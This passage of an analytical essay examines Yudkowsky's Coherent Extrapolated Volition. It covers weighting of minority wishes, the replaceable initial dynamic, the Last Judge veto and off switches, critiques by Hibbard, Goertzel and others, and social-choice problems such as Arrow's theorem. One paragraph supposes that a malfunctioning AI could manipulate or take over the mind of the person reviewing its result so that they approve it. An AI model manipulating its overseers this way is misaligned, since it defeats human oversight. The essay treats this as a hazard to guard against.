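- the majority: 60 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3.6
- the minority: 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1

The minority wins easily, although the majority outnumbers it six to one. Other formulas would fit his description equally well. If the formula used the square root of strength, the minority would win by only about 8.5 to 8.0, and a slightly less muddled majority would beat it. So the programmers have to choose a formula, and their choice can change the result. They also need a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, which is hard even with a complete model of both brains.

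In his later page on Arbital, Yudkowsky used the idea to reassure people who care about animals. He doubted that most people would benefit much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them nearly anything else, so he thought a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. He referred to Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates can use most of their limited influence on the decision that matters most to them.

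But a rule that helps passionate minorities can also help malicious ones. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that in Bostrom's original version, the delegates negotiate on the understanding that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If everyone else would choose Heaven, the expected value to them of a breakdown in negotiations is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 per cent can then demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky added a note to the page in 2023 agreeing that nobody should use this starting point. The 2004 essay avoids this flaw because disagreement there leads to inaction. The AI leaves options open where wishes diverge, and the whole attempt fails if nothing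 coheres.

### Why it should be easier to forbid than to command

Yudkowsky used "influence" to mean what the AI actually does based on coherent wishes. He wanted the AI to need less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to push humanity into one. If there are a thousand possible futures, forbidding one leaves 999, while commanding one rules out all the others, so a mistaken command usually does far more harm than a mistaken prohibition.

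Yudkowsky applied the same caution to wishes that are hard to explain to people now. He thought our wiser selves should find it easy to warn us but much harder to give us orders. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He did not think this was a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he thought it was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

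The rule depends on telling a prohibition from a command, which isn't always easy. "Nobody may die of old age" forbids one thing, but it would change almost every life on Earth. Yudkowsky's condition that the forbidden range be narrow helps a little, since the futures in which people die of old age are not a narrow range. But someone must decide how to divide up the futures before anyone can measure which ranges are narrow.

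### The initial dynamic

Yudkowsky expected to get some of these rules wrong, so he did not want them to be permanent. The initial dynamic is the first procedure the programmers write for working out what humanity wants, and the result of that procedure may replace it. It would work roughly like this:

1. The programmers write a first procedure, D₀.
2. The AI applies D₀ to its models of the people now alive and works out what procedure they would choose.
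3. If they would choose a different one, D₁, the AI replaces D₀ with D₁.
4. D₁ can replace itself in the same way, until some procedure leads to its own approval or people choose to do something else.

They might choose a better way of extrapolating wishes, but they might also choose a legislature, a constitution or no Friendly AI at all. Yudkowsky's most general version of the question was what code humanity wants to run.

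The programmers therefore need a procedure that is exact enough to run and good enough to answer very complicated questions, but it doesn't have to be the best one. Yudkowsky compared this to building an AI that is just clever enough to improve its own code. But a flaw in D₀ could distort the judgement that is supposed to correct it. For example, if D₀ gives too much weight to people who are sure of themselves, they may well vote to keep it that way. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures could lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

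On the SL4 mailing list, Michael Roy Ames interpreted the collective volition as data the AI would consult to work out how to satisfy people. Yudkowsky (2004) objected in *Re: Collective Volition* that an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human utility functions could alter people to make them easy to satisfy. He wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humanity would *decide*, including decisions about the AI's code. Deciding covers more than wanting, because people also decide whether to look for the best option or settle for a good one. Christiano's later formula ends with a fixed utility function, but Yudkowsky did not want to fix even that much in advance.

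### Did Yudkowsky declare CEV obsolete?

CEV could ask humanity what it wants and then perhaps disappear, or it could go on running the world, which Yudkowsky called CEV as a "Nice Place to Live". He imagined that in such a world the AI would set a small number of background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone. These rules would be more like facts of nature than laws. One such rule today, which he thought was terrible, is that everyone grows old, gets weaker and dies. People should be able to understand the new rules and learn all of them in a reasonable time.

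Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to build these ideas into the initial dynamic because they were guesses, would make the AI more complicated, and would be harder to remove later than to add. They would also be pointless if people did not want to live under CEV. He hoped CEV would give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. A person's present decisions already count for something in the extrapolation, and they would count for more as people became wiser, until ordinary voting could take over.

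An old version of LessWrong's wiki article on CEV claims that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after publishing it. Others made the claim too. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, for example, a reader recalled that Yudkowsky had marked the document "slightly obsolete" in 2004 and had reported no progress since.

When Yudkowsky wrote "This essay is already obsolete!", he meant the text, not the idea. The change of mind he mentioned on its first page was his realization that he had been mixing up CEV's two purposes, as an initial dynamic and as a place to live. He then demoted the rules about coherence and influence. They now belonged to CEV as a place to live, and could appear in the initial dynamic only if they did not get in the way of replacing it. He reasoned that if every change required a compromise, people could hardly ever get rid of the programmers' first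 attempt, and would even have to compromise about whether to stop compromising. He therefore thought a "sufficiently strong win" should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he might scrap CEV in 2005, but he didn't. His *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) refers readers to the 2004 essay for his argument against giving an AI a bag of good ideas as its goal. The Arbital page on CEV, which he and others last updated in August 2023, still presents it as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, provided the builders can reliably give it such a complicated goal.

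The demotion matters more than the remark about being obsolete, because the rules that let a determined 10 per cent block a lukewarm 60 per cent may no longer apply when humanity makes its first and most important choice, which is what the later rules will be. This change removed an obstacle to correcting the programmers' mistakes, but it also removed some of the protection for minorities. Yudkowsky did not say how large a "sufficiently strong win" would have to be.

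### Why start with everyone together?

Some readers asked why the AI should combine people's wishes at all, when it could extrapolate each person separately and give each of them what they would want. Anyone who liked majority decisions could choose to be bound by them. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but was a bad initial one, because humanity could start with a joint decision and use it to give every individual a separate sphere. Starting with separate spheres would mean that the programmers had already settled who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other, and nobody could later change this for everyone.

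Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with infants. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, and only its parents and genes direct it towards adulthood. An AI that served the baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into a very powerful baby, to its parents' horror. Yudkowsky expected around 95 per cent of people to object, but he could also imagine a later civilisation asking who they were to judge the baby's choice. If the AI started by extrapolating humanity together, the majority could settle the matter and also decide whether chimpanzees should have a say in the next round, whereas if it started with each individual separately, the programmers would have settled it by accident.

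This is a good argument about the programmers' mistakes, but it is less convincing from a minority's point of view. Only the majority can turn a joint arrangement into separate ones whenever it likes. If the first joint decision takes away the minority's vote, the minority cannot reverse that either.

Christian Rovner raised a similar worry. He did not want power over anyone else, and he did not want a majority to have power over him. Yudkowsky replied that building this protection into the AI would still mean choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf. He had once been a libertarian strict enough to rule out even the slightest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design an AI that allows coercion, even given his argument about which mistakes people can undo. The argument thus works best for people who share his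 uncertainty about individual rights, since someone who is certain of them has little reason to accept the risk.

The programmers also have to decide who "everyone" is. On Arbital, Yudkowsky chose all humans now alive, including babies and tribes who have never heard of AI. He left out other mammals because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and because people could still choose to protect or include them if that was right. He noticed that the same reasoning would justify extrapolating only the people who built the AI, since they too could choose to include everyone else. He rejected this because living people can support the project or fight it, and because "everyone alive" is a simple place to draw the line. Babies, like animals and the dead, cannot complain about being left out, but he included them because he thought ignoring living people for being powerless would be acting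 like a jerk.

### Advice for hostile programmers

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who gets to program the AI. Readers sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmed it. His first, technical answer was that the programmers would probably make the same kind of mistake as everyone else, and the AI would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He was more worried about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, who would build an AI sooner and fill the solar system with something else.

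Yudkowsky then made the case harder by supposing that these terrorists are brilliant enough to solve the technical problems. They keep all their beliefs and aims, but also fear ruining the future of Islam through a mistake they cannot see. One of them asks what advice they should give an atheist American Jew who is writing a superintelligence and sincerely wants to avoid a disaster. Another says that the programmer should study the Qur'an and implement it, but the programmer would never take that advice. He would only take advice that he would also want the terrorists to follow.

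Yudkowsky was describing himself, and he did the same exercise from his side, asking what he would tell the terrorists and resolving to do that himself. He thought they would tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to extrapolate a wiser Eliezer instead. They would also tell him to include the whole world, because they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. They might ask him to extrapolate far enough for everybody to see the truth of Islam, which they expected to happen.

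Yudkowsky dealt with selfishness more quickly. His example is a man called Dennis, who thinks that he should own the world and calls any other arrangement unfair. Yudkowsky invited third parties to advise him about Dennis, but said he would delete each adviser's name from whatever they proposed. Advisers therefore could not claim the world for themselves, and they would have no obvious reason to recommend giving it to Dennis.

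His page on Arbital compares such an agreement to one between two physicists. Millikan thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and an invented colleague, Nannikan, thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants the other's number in the AI, and both would dislike a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But they can agree to give the AI a good method of reasoning from evidence and let it find the answer.

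The comparison works if both sides are more confident in the method than in their own answer. A physicist will normally give up his number if the measurements contradict it, but a believer who is certain of a revelation may conclude that any method leading to atheism must be broken. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this problem, since he hoped the terrorists would have safeguards to stop them from discovering that everyone ends up an atheist and being tempted to meddle. Their agreement would then depend partly on nobody knowing the result. He also admitted that he did not know whether several equally cautious AI projects would find something to fight over.

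A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that "everyone alive, with equal weight" would prevent a fight. Someone rich could propose weighting people by their current influence, someone old-fashioned could propose including everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children could argue for including future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who are best placed to cause trouble. If the aim is to leave nobody with a reason to defect, the commenter thought, it would be more natural to give powerful people enough to keep them satisfied. This is a strong objection to using equal weights to prevent conflict, but it doesn't address fairness, which was Yudkowsky's other reason for wanting them.

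Bill Hibbard, who had proposed basing an AI's values on human happiness, objected that Yudkowsky was telling people to ignore politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) found it hard to imagine the Singularity Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense to the first true AI. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee whose work the government tried to suppress after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. One case doesn't prove much about AI, but if Hibbard was right, governments would have a reason to fight over the machine no matter how fair its programmers were.

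### Stopping the AI without steering it

Yudkowsky also considered what to do if the initial dynamic runs exactly as designed and the result is still terrible. Part of his answer was that the AI should not guess when people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory. It should leave the problem open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. He accepted that humanity might turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense. The project would then have failed, but he wanted it to fail "visibly and safely".

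Hibbard, who doubted that the extrapolation would ever converge, pointed out that a safe shutdown would not stop other people from building a superintelligence by other methods. He was right, and this is a particular problem for Yudkowsky, because he believed that there were many careless projects and that cheaper computers kept making their work easier. Shutting down would prevent harm from this one AI but leave in place the danger that the AI was meant to remove.

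Another possible check is the Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome of CEV and can only approve it or stop it. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded. Limiting the Judge's answer to a single bit prevents him or her from adding personal preferences to the future, but the decision is still very difficult.

Yudkowsky compared showing the future to people today with showing America in 2000 to people from America in 1800. Some would be horrified that the federal government had overruled the states on slavery. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a mistake if it led to this. He thought something in a good future was guaranteed to horrify people today. The Judge would therefore need to tell whether a future that looked revolting was a moral advance or a real disaster. For example, the Judge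 would have to decide whether to stop the AI if the extrapolated majority sided with the infants against their weeping parents. Yudkowsky did not trust his own answer, and thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

Yudkowsky was not sure that a Last Judge was necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until he saw that it worked better than he did, including the AI's ability to check itself. Deciding whether a human should check it as well would require a future theory of Friendly AI.

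The later page on Arbital explains why it is unsafe either to look at the result of a CEV or to refuse to look. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV and looked at the result, they would have been appalled to find so few glorious deaths in battle, and tempted to override it. If they had refused to look, a programming mistake might have turned their world into paperclips. As a compromise, Yudkowsky suggested that one volunteer look at the result and answer 1 or 0, in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would stop anyone outside from learning what the volunteer saw and using it to change the result in their own favour. He also warned that the simulated future might contain things that could damage or take over the mind of anyone who looks at it. Limiting the answer to one bit doesn't protect against this, because a malfunctioning AI would only need to make the volunteer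 answer 1.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought a yes-or-no verdict was too crude. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) imagined that minds tend to settle into one of a few final outlooks as they become very intelligent, and that a person's upbringing and surroundings affect which one. The AI could implement the most common outlook, but Goertzel wasn't comfortable with that. A Judge might prefer to divide the universe among the outlooks in proportion to how common they were, but this might be something that no mind with any of those outlooks wanted.

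Goertzel suggested repeating the process instead. The AI would extrapolate humanity's wishes, people would study the result together, and another machine would then extrapolate the wishes of those people. If several successive results roughly agreed, people could begin to trust them. Goertzel called these ideas highly science-fictional and did not offer them as a solution. His process would give living people a much larger part than a Last Judge would. But Yudkowsky thought that even seeing a CEV's reasoning would harm people, because they should invent their own philosophies rather than ask a machine for them. If each result were published, everybody could also see whether they had a reason to fight over the next one.

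Yudkowsky held that the programmers must not adjust a running CEV to get a result they like, which he regarded as taking over the world. They may refuse to take part, vote to destroy the AI, or leave that decision to a Last Judge. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Eventually they must make a final decision to set the AI running for good, after which they have no more power over it than anyone else.

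If they stop the AI, they may try again with a different starting point, and he allowed "at least three tries". Choosing one of three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and he used this number to measure how much the programmers would influence the future. Choosing one of sixteen would take 4 bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many attempts was incompetent. The Arbital page adds a better reason for the limit, which is that after a dozen failures, the version that passes is probably the first one whose flaws nobody can see.

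The number of bits measures the choice between the candidates, not the programmers' freedom in writing them. Yudkowsky's examples of a second attempt included extrapolating an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Three candidates of this kind could favour the programmers' own morality far more than sixteen neutral ones. He knew that people might accuse him of gerrymandering, and answered that it might still be better to continue than to let humanity perish.

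### If only a fifth of people are kind

These checks matter most in a case that Yudkowsky raised against his own proposal. Suppose that only 20 per cent of people are kind, or would become kind if they knew more and thought longer. The other 80 per cent would not vote for anything that hurts themselves. But they might pass a rule that doesn't affect them, letting anyone with enough computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. They could also take the vote away from the kind 20 per cent, or make sure those people grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

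The old rules on coherence might have helped. In the invented formula, with clarity at 0.9 on both sides, an 80 per cent majority that mildly wants such a rule (strength 0.2) scores 14.4, and a 20 per cent minority strongly against it (strength 0.9) scores 16.2 and blocks it. If the majority's strength rises to 0.6, it scores 43.2 and gets its way. But Yudkowsky had just made it uncertain whether the coherence rules would apply to the first decision at all.

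Yudkowsky considered the case unlikely, though he called his own evidence worthless, since it was only an impression that people in every culture wish to be better. He had a stronger reply to those who think that humans in general are rotten. He argued that they must be comparing humans with something nicer, and that CEV can extrapolate this idea because a human brain produced it. This shows that at least the person complaining has some kindness to work with, but not that 80 per cent of people do.

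Yudkowsky refused to add a rule against torture because any extra rule would make the AI more complicated and might forbid something that was better than it looked. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would adopt its own bill of rights, but he thought asking humanity would be a farce if the programmers fixed the outcome in advance. So in the worst case, preventing a bad outcome depends on the Last Judge, or on the programmers switching the AI off and trying again.

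He later became less willing to leave it at that. On Arbital he restated the problem with 90 per cent of humanity selfish, and assumed that they would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that even a strongly opposed minority could not outweigh them. He then proposed a longer procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They may approve or reject the first result but not edit it.
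3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore the welfare of others if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

The AI must also remove any thought about the veto from the extrapolated people, so that they don't aim for a result that barely passes. Yudkowsky defended the third step as poetic justice, because someone who would happily ignore everyone else if he had the power can't fairly complain when they ignore that part of him.

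This handles the worst case better than a single Judge with a button, without showing anybody the result. But it gives the project's backers a special power, whereas in 2004 Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. The scheme works only if the contributors belong to the kind minority, and he had to assume that they would. The conscious beings whom the majority wants to create and torture do not exist yet, so they have no vote at any stage, and their safety depends entirely on whether enough of the people with a veto care about them.

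## Whether humanity's extrapolated wishes would agree

Yudkowsky's later procedure gives contributors a veto but still begins by extrapolating everyone's wishes together, and critics have doubted that this would produce an answer. People might keep disagreeing however long they reflect. The AI would then need a rule for combining their wishes, and different rules give different results. Somebody also has to decide whose wishes to include, and leaving a group out can make agreement look easier than it is.

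### Would reflection bring people together?

In a LessWrong thread mainly about oracles, Stuart Armstrong of FHI considered a CEV built from Hitler and Gandhi. He thought it would leave out whatever the two men disagreed about, including violence and the treatment of Jews, so nobody could predict what the AI would do about either. He proposed treating its attitude to both as random. One reader replied that CEV didn't work like that, but admitted that the theory was vague enough to allow many versions.

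Armstrong then simplified the case to two people, one who thinks violence ennobles people and another who thinks it degrades them. He asked whether their combined CEV would be the same as that of two people who don't care about violence, or would lean in a predictable direction. The reader thought the extrapolated pair would plausibly no longer disagree, but couldn't say what they would agree on. Armstrong thought this sounded worse, because most possible futures are bad and a process with an unknown end point will probably end in one of them. Others objected that not knowing the result doesn't make it random. If CEV captures the key parts of what people want, they can expect to like the outcome even if they can't describe it. Armstrong granted that CEV would probably avoid anything all humans consider bad, such as paperclips, but he doubted that it would capture the key parts of what people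 want.

Readers also disagreed about whether Hitler's hatred would survive extrapolation. One thought that apparent insanity often rests on false beliefs or inconsistency, so CEV might remove it and leave wishes much like anyone else's. Another replied that CEV doesn't automatically give people sane preferences, and that some extrapolated person might want a universe full of stabbing victims. This reader thought that assuming everyone would converge does little harm in daily life but is dangerous when designing an AI. Armstrong was uneasy even about agreement. If his extrapolated wishes and Hitler's came out the same, their disagreement over killing Jews would have had no effect on the result, and that made him worry about what the result contained.

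Extrapolated wishes could agree without being arbitrary, though the worry is understandable. Two students who get different answers to a sum will agree after checking it, and the right answer doesn't depend on which of them made the mistake. Similarly, if Hitler's hatred depended on a conspiracy theory, correcting the theory might remove the hatred, and the original difference between him and Gandhi ought not to affect the result. Armstrong's point applies to whatever the two men would still dispute once both knew the facts. The coherence rule in the 2004 essay would stop the AI from acting on those disputes, but Gandhi would hardly call an AI neutral if it left open whether murder is wrong.

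Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, doubted that correcting people's beliefs would reveal a stable set of values. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011) he compared a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill many animals and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, could end up empty. In other circumstances the hunter might have become a vegetarian mathematician. Kruel concluded that no set of values is what a person "really" wants, because circumstances, including learning, produce a person's values. In his example, the hunter starts studying to become a better hunter, picks up some ethical theory, and ends up wanting to eliminate poverty in a distant country. Kruel asked how much of that wish comes from the man's original values and how much is a side effect of the studying.

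Kruel's smaller examples were easier to answer. He observed that nobody watches a film they already know, and one reader replied, much like Railton, that someone who has seen a film may still recommend it. Another thought Kruel had mistaken means for ends, since the mathematician may care about the puzzle or about status from publishing. On that view, the hunter and the mathematician could want much the same things and get them in different ways. A third said that if wishes depend on circumstances, the AI should work out which general principles people would want to use in each set of circumstances. That is a better question, but Kruel's problem remains if the hunter and the mathematician he might have become would answer it differently, as they could.

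Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill made a more systematic case against convergence in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They asked whether people with superintelligent advisers would come to share an accurate view of what makes the future good, and act on it. Today's agreement on the value of health, wealth and autonomy may not last once everyone has plenty of them, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences will both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second would see little value in that.

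People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compared them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers must be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have separated them widely. A one-degree difference puts them about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 2.8 kilometres apart after 100 miles.

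Moorhouse and MacAskill thought people's moral views were more likely to converge if objective moral truths exist. But they expected the truth to seem so strange to most people that many would not act on it, or would prefer not to find out. If there are no such truths, they saw no reason why people with different intuitions and ways of reflecting should reach the same view. Even two people who decide that only total happiness matters would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

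Not all of this counts against CEV. A man whose wiser self would spend his partner's birthday money on strangers can ignore that advice, but an AI running CEV could act on the wiser self's wishes without persuading him first. Many people would consider this a reason not to build it. Forethought also sets a very demanding target, which is for humanity to achieve most of the value it could. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at under 1 per cent of what it might be, and now estimates 5 to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky thought agreement on "emergency first aid" might be enough, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find the most agreement on diseases and poverty.

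Hibbard doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would converge, more because of the limits of prediction than because of ethics. An AI that predicts what people will want gets a range of possible futures, each with a probability, and there may be no collective wish that holds across all of them, however powerful the AI is. Yudkowsky's "spread" measures this uncertainty but does not reduce it.

### Combining wishes that still differ

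If people still disagree after extrapolation, the AI could let the extrapolated people vote. This can go wrong with only three voters. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must decide whether humanity should live in gardens, in cities or among the stars, and rank the options from best to worst:

- Ann: gardens, cities, stars
- Ben: cities, stars, gardens
- Cara: stars, gardens, cities

Ann and Cara prefer gardens to cities, Ann and Ben prefer cities to stars, and Ben and Cara prefer stars to gardens. Each majority is two to one, but the three results form a circle. No utility function can represent this, because gardens would need a higher number than cities, cities than stars, and stars than gardens. If the AI holds two votes in a row, the winner depends on the order, so whoever sets the order chooses the future. A vote between gardens and cities, followed by a vote between the winner and stars, ends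 with stars. Starting with cities against stars ends with gardens, and starting with stars against gardens ends with cities.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists these conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- Unrestricted domain: the method can handle any coherent individual rankings.
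- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- Non-dictatorship: the group does not always follow the strict preferences of one person.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's choice between A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow showed that no method meets all of these conditions and always gives a consistent group ranking. The result applies to two or more people and three or more options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Majority voting meets the conditions but can rank the options in a circle.

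Giving each option points for its place in people's rankings avoids the circle but violates the last condition. Suppose three people out of five prefer gardens to cities, and then the AI adds a third option, the stars. A first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. The three rank gardens first, cities second and stars third, while the other two rank cities first, stars second and gardens third. Gardens get 6 points, cities 7 and stars 2. Cities now win, even though the new option came last and nobody changed their preference between gardens and cities. A superintelligence would keep running into this problem because it would keep thinking of new options.

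CEV might avoid this problem by relaxing the first condition, because it needs to handle only the disagreements that survive extrapolation, not every conceivable one. If Cara came to rank gardens last and cities second, cities would beat both alternatives and the circle would disappear. With three options, it is enough for everyone to agree that a particular one isn't the worst. So voting could work if people's wishes partly converged, but the programmers have no guarantee that they would.

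Muehlhauser hoped to get around Arrow's impossibility theorem by measuring how strongly people prefer things. In a post signed lukeprog (2011), *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagined an AI whose simulated people have come to agree on the facts but not on what they want. Arrow's theorem is a problem if the AI has only the order of each person's preferences, such as A over B. He argued that it isn't a problem if the AI also has their strength, such as A being 2.3 times better than B for that person. Some economists doubted that such numbers mean anything, because choices reveal no natural unit of preference. Muehlhauser claimed that neuroscientists had found one, the rate at which nerve cells fire.

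Suppose the AI has numbers of this kind for the original three voters:

| | Gardens | Cities | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cara | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Gardens win, and there is no circle. But the AI could double all of Ben's numbers, and they would still describe the same choices, including his choices between gambles. The totals would then be 19, 26 and 14, and cities would win. Wei Dai raised this objection under Muehlhauser's post. A person's preferences are compatible with infinitely many scales, and he thought it morally indefensible to use whichever one the person's brain happens to use. roystgnr pointed out that he could modify his own brain to multiply all his utilities by 100. He would make the same decisions but have far more "votes". Scott Alexander worried that the brain signal might measure what people want, when CEV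 should use what they approve of. Muehlhauser told Wei Dai that he did not know how to solve the scaling problem and that it was beyond the scope of the post.

One remedy is to rescale everybody's numbers so that they run from 0 to 10, as they do in the table. Ben then gains nothing by doubling his numbers, but the result again depends on which options are listed. Suppose the AI adds a fourth future, a war, which Ben and Cara rate at 0 and Ann at −90. To fit Ann's numbers between 0 and 10, the AI must shrink the differences between her other options, so that gardens get 10, cities 9.6 and stars 9. The totals are now 19 for gardens, 19.6 for cities and 21 for stars, so adding a war that nobody wants has moved stars from last place to first.

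A commenter in the LessWrong thread *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* found the same difficulty in a theorem by Kalai and Schmeidler, which extends Arrow's approach to numerical preferences. Using people's raw numbers avoids the difficulty but allows "utility monsters", beings who gain so much from everything that giving them whatever they want produces the highest total. The commenter thought a theorem by John Harsanyi was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. Harsanyi showed, roughly, that if each person and the group maximise expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. He did not show what the weights should be. In the example, the weight on Ben decides between gardens and cities, so a programmer who sets it makes the choice the AI was supposed to leave to the voters.

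### Goertzel's alternative

Ben Goertzel wanted to combine people's present values without first working out what better versions of them would want. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) rewrote Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve as a story about marriage. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that without this unconscious attraction the idea of marrying her would disgust him. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, marrying Susie is not part of Fred's volition. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that interfered with him for that kind of reason. He thought that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way.

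Goertzel proposed that a computer take the goals and beliefs people hold now and search for a single set that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people actually hold, and support from evidence. The last criterion removes some false beliefs, but the computer doesn't have to predict who Fred would become without them. One reason Goertzel wanted to search close to people's present views was his experience with a reasoning program. When he repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time, he sometimes ended up very far from the original set even though a consistent set lay nearby. He suspected that CEV could drift in a similar way, though he acknowledged that his experiments were not the same thing as CEV.

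Goertzel's method leaves many settings open, including how to take the average. Suppose plan X is at a distance of 1 from the views of nine people and 10 from those of a tenth, while plan Y is 2.5 from everyone's. By the ordinary average, X is closer, at 1.9. If the computer instead squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, X is at about 3.3 and Y is closer, because squaring gives more weight to the tenth person's large distance. Goertzel considered it an advantage that people could argue about such settings, and suspected that CEV would have just as many if anyone wrote it down precisely. He may well be right about CEV, but in that case his method is no less arbitrary, though it is easier to inspect.

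Goertzel later changed the name to Coherent Blended Volition because readers confused aggregating with averaging. The new term comes from *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). According to the reference article *Coherent Blended Volition*, a blend combines important parts of different views into something new, and everyone whose views go into it must agree that it contains enough of their own. People make the blend together, with tools such as the internet, instead of leaving it to an AI. Requiring consent protects the tenth person better than any average, but it also lets one person block the result, as Gandhi would have good reason to do if a blend contained enough of Hitler's views to satisfy Hitler.

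### Whose minds count

All these calculations start from a list of participants. Yudkowsky listed the humans now alive and left animals and future people to their goodwill. Forethought's essay gives a reason to worry about relying on that goodwill. Much past progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who never exist cannot object to that. CEV does not depend on complaints, since extrapolated humans would know what a chicken feels, but this knowledge would help the chicken only if they also cared about its feelings.

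The AI could extrapolate the animals too, but it is hard to say what this means. A commenter under Kruel's post used dogs as an example. Humans could design a pleasant virtual world for them, make them immortal and more intelligent, remove their urge to dominate one another, and perhaps teach them to make art. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. But the commenter admitted that this applies a human's idea of a good life to dogs, which currently want to dominate other dogs and gorge on raw meat. Another reader warned against treating "would not complain afterwards" as "would choose". Humans, too, can be content with a life they would not have chosen. The commenter thought there might be endless stable utopias that people would be content with, in which case CEV has no single outcome to find.

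Future people cause a further difficulty because the AI's decision affects who they will be. If future people could vote, a plan that all eight billion living people opposed would win if it created 100 billion people who were delighted by it. A rival plan that created 100 billion people with the opposite tastes would win in the same way. Anyone who could copy digital minds could easily add voters. Counting only people already alive avoids the problem, but it excludes the largest group affected by the decision.

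Hibbard's complaint that CEV neglects politics is about who would get to draw up this list. He predicted that the US government would take over a successful project. He also expected that if the Institute's supporters entered politics to stop rival AI projects, they would lose the argument, because voters would benefit enormously from more intelligent machines. Ed Porter, commenting on Goertzel's post, similarly thought that CEV and its alternatives would have little effect unless the people who build AI decided that such limits were in their own interest.

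Hibbard proposed that the AI recognise happiness and unhappiness in all humans and combine them using a formula that gives extra weight to unhappiness and to the long term. The AI would keep interacting with people, whereas he thought CEV would calculate a "final" collective wish in advance. He overstated this contrast, because Yudkowsky intended CEV's initial dynamic to be replaceable. Hibbard's formula also needs a way to compare one person's happiness with another's, and it covers only humans.

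### The pluralist objection

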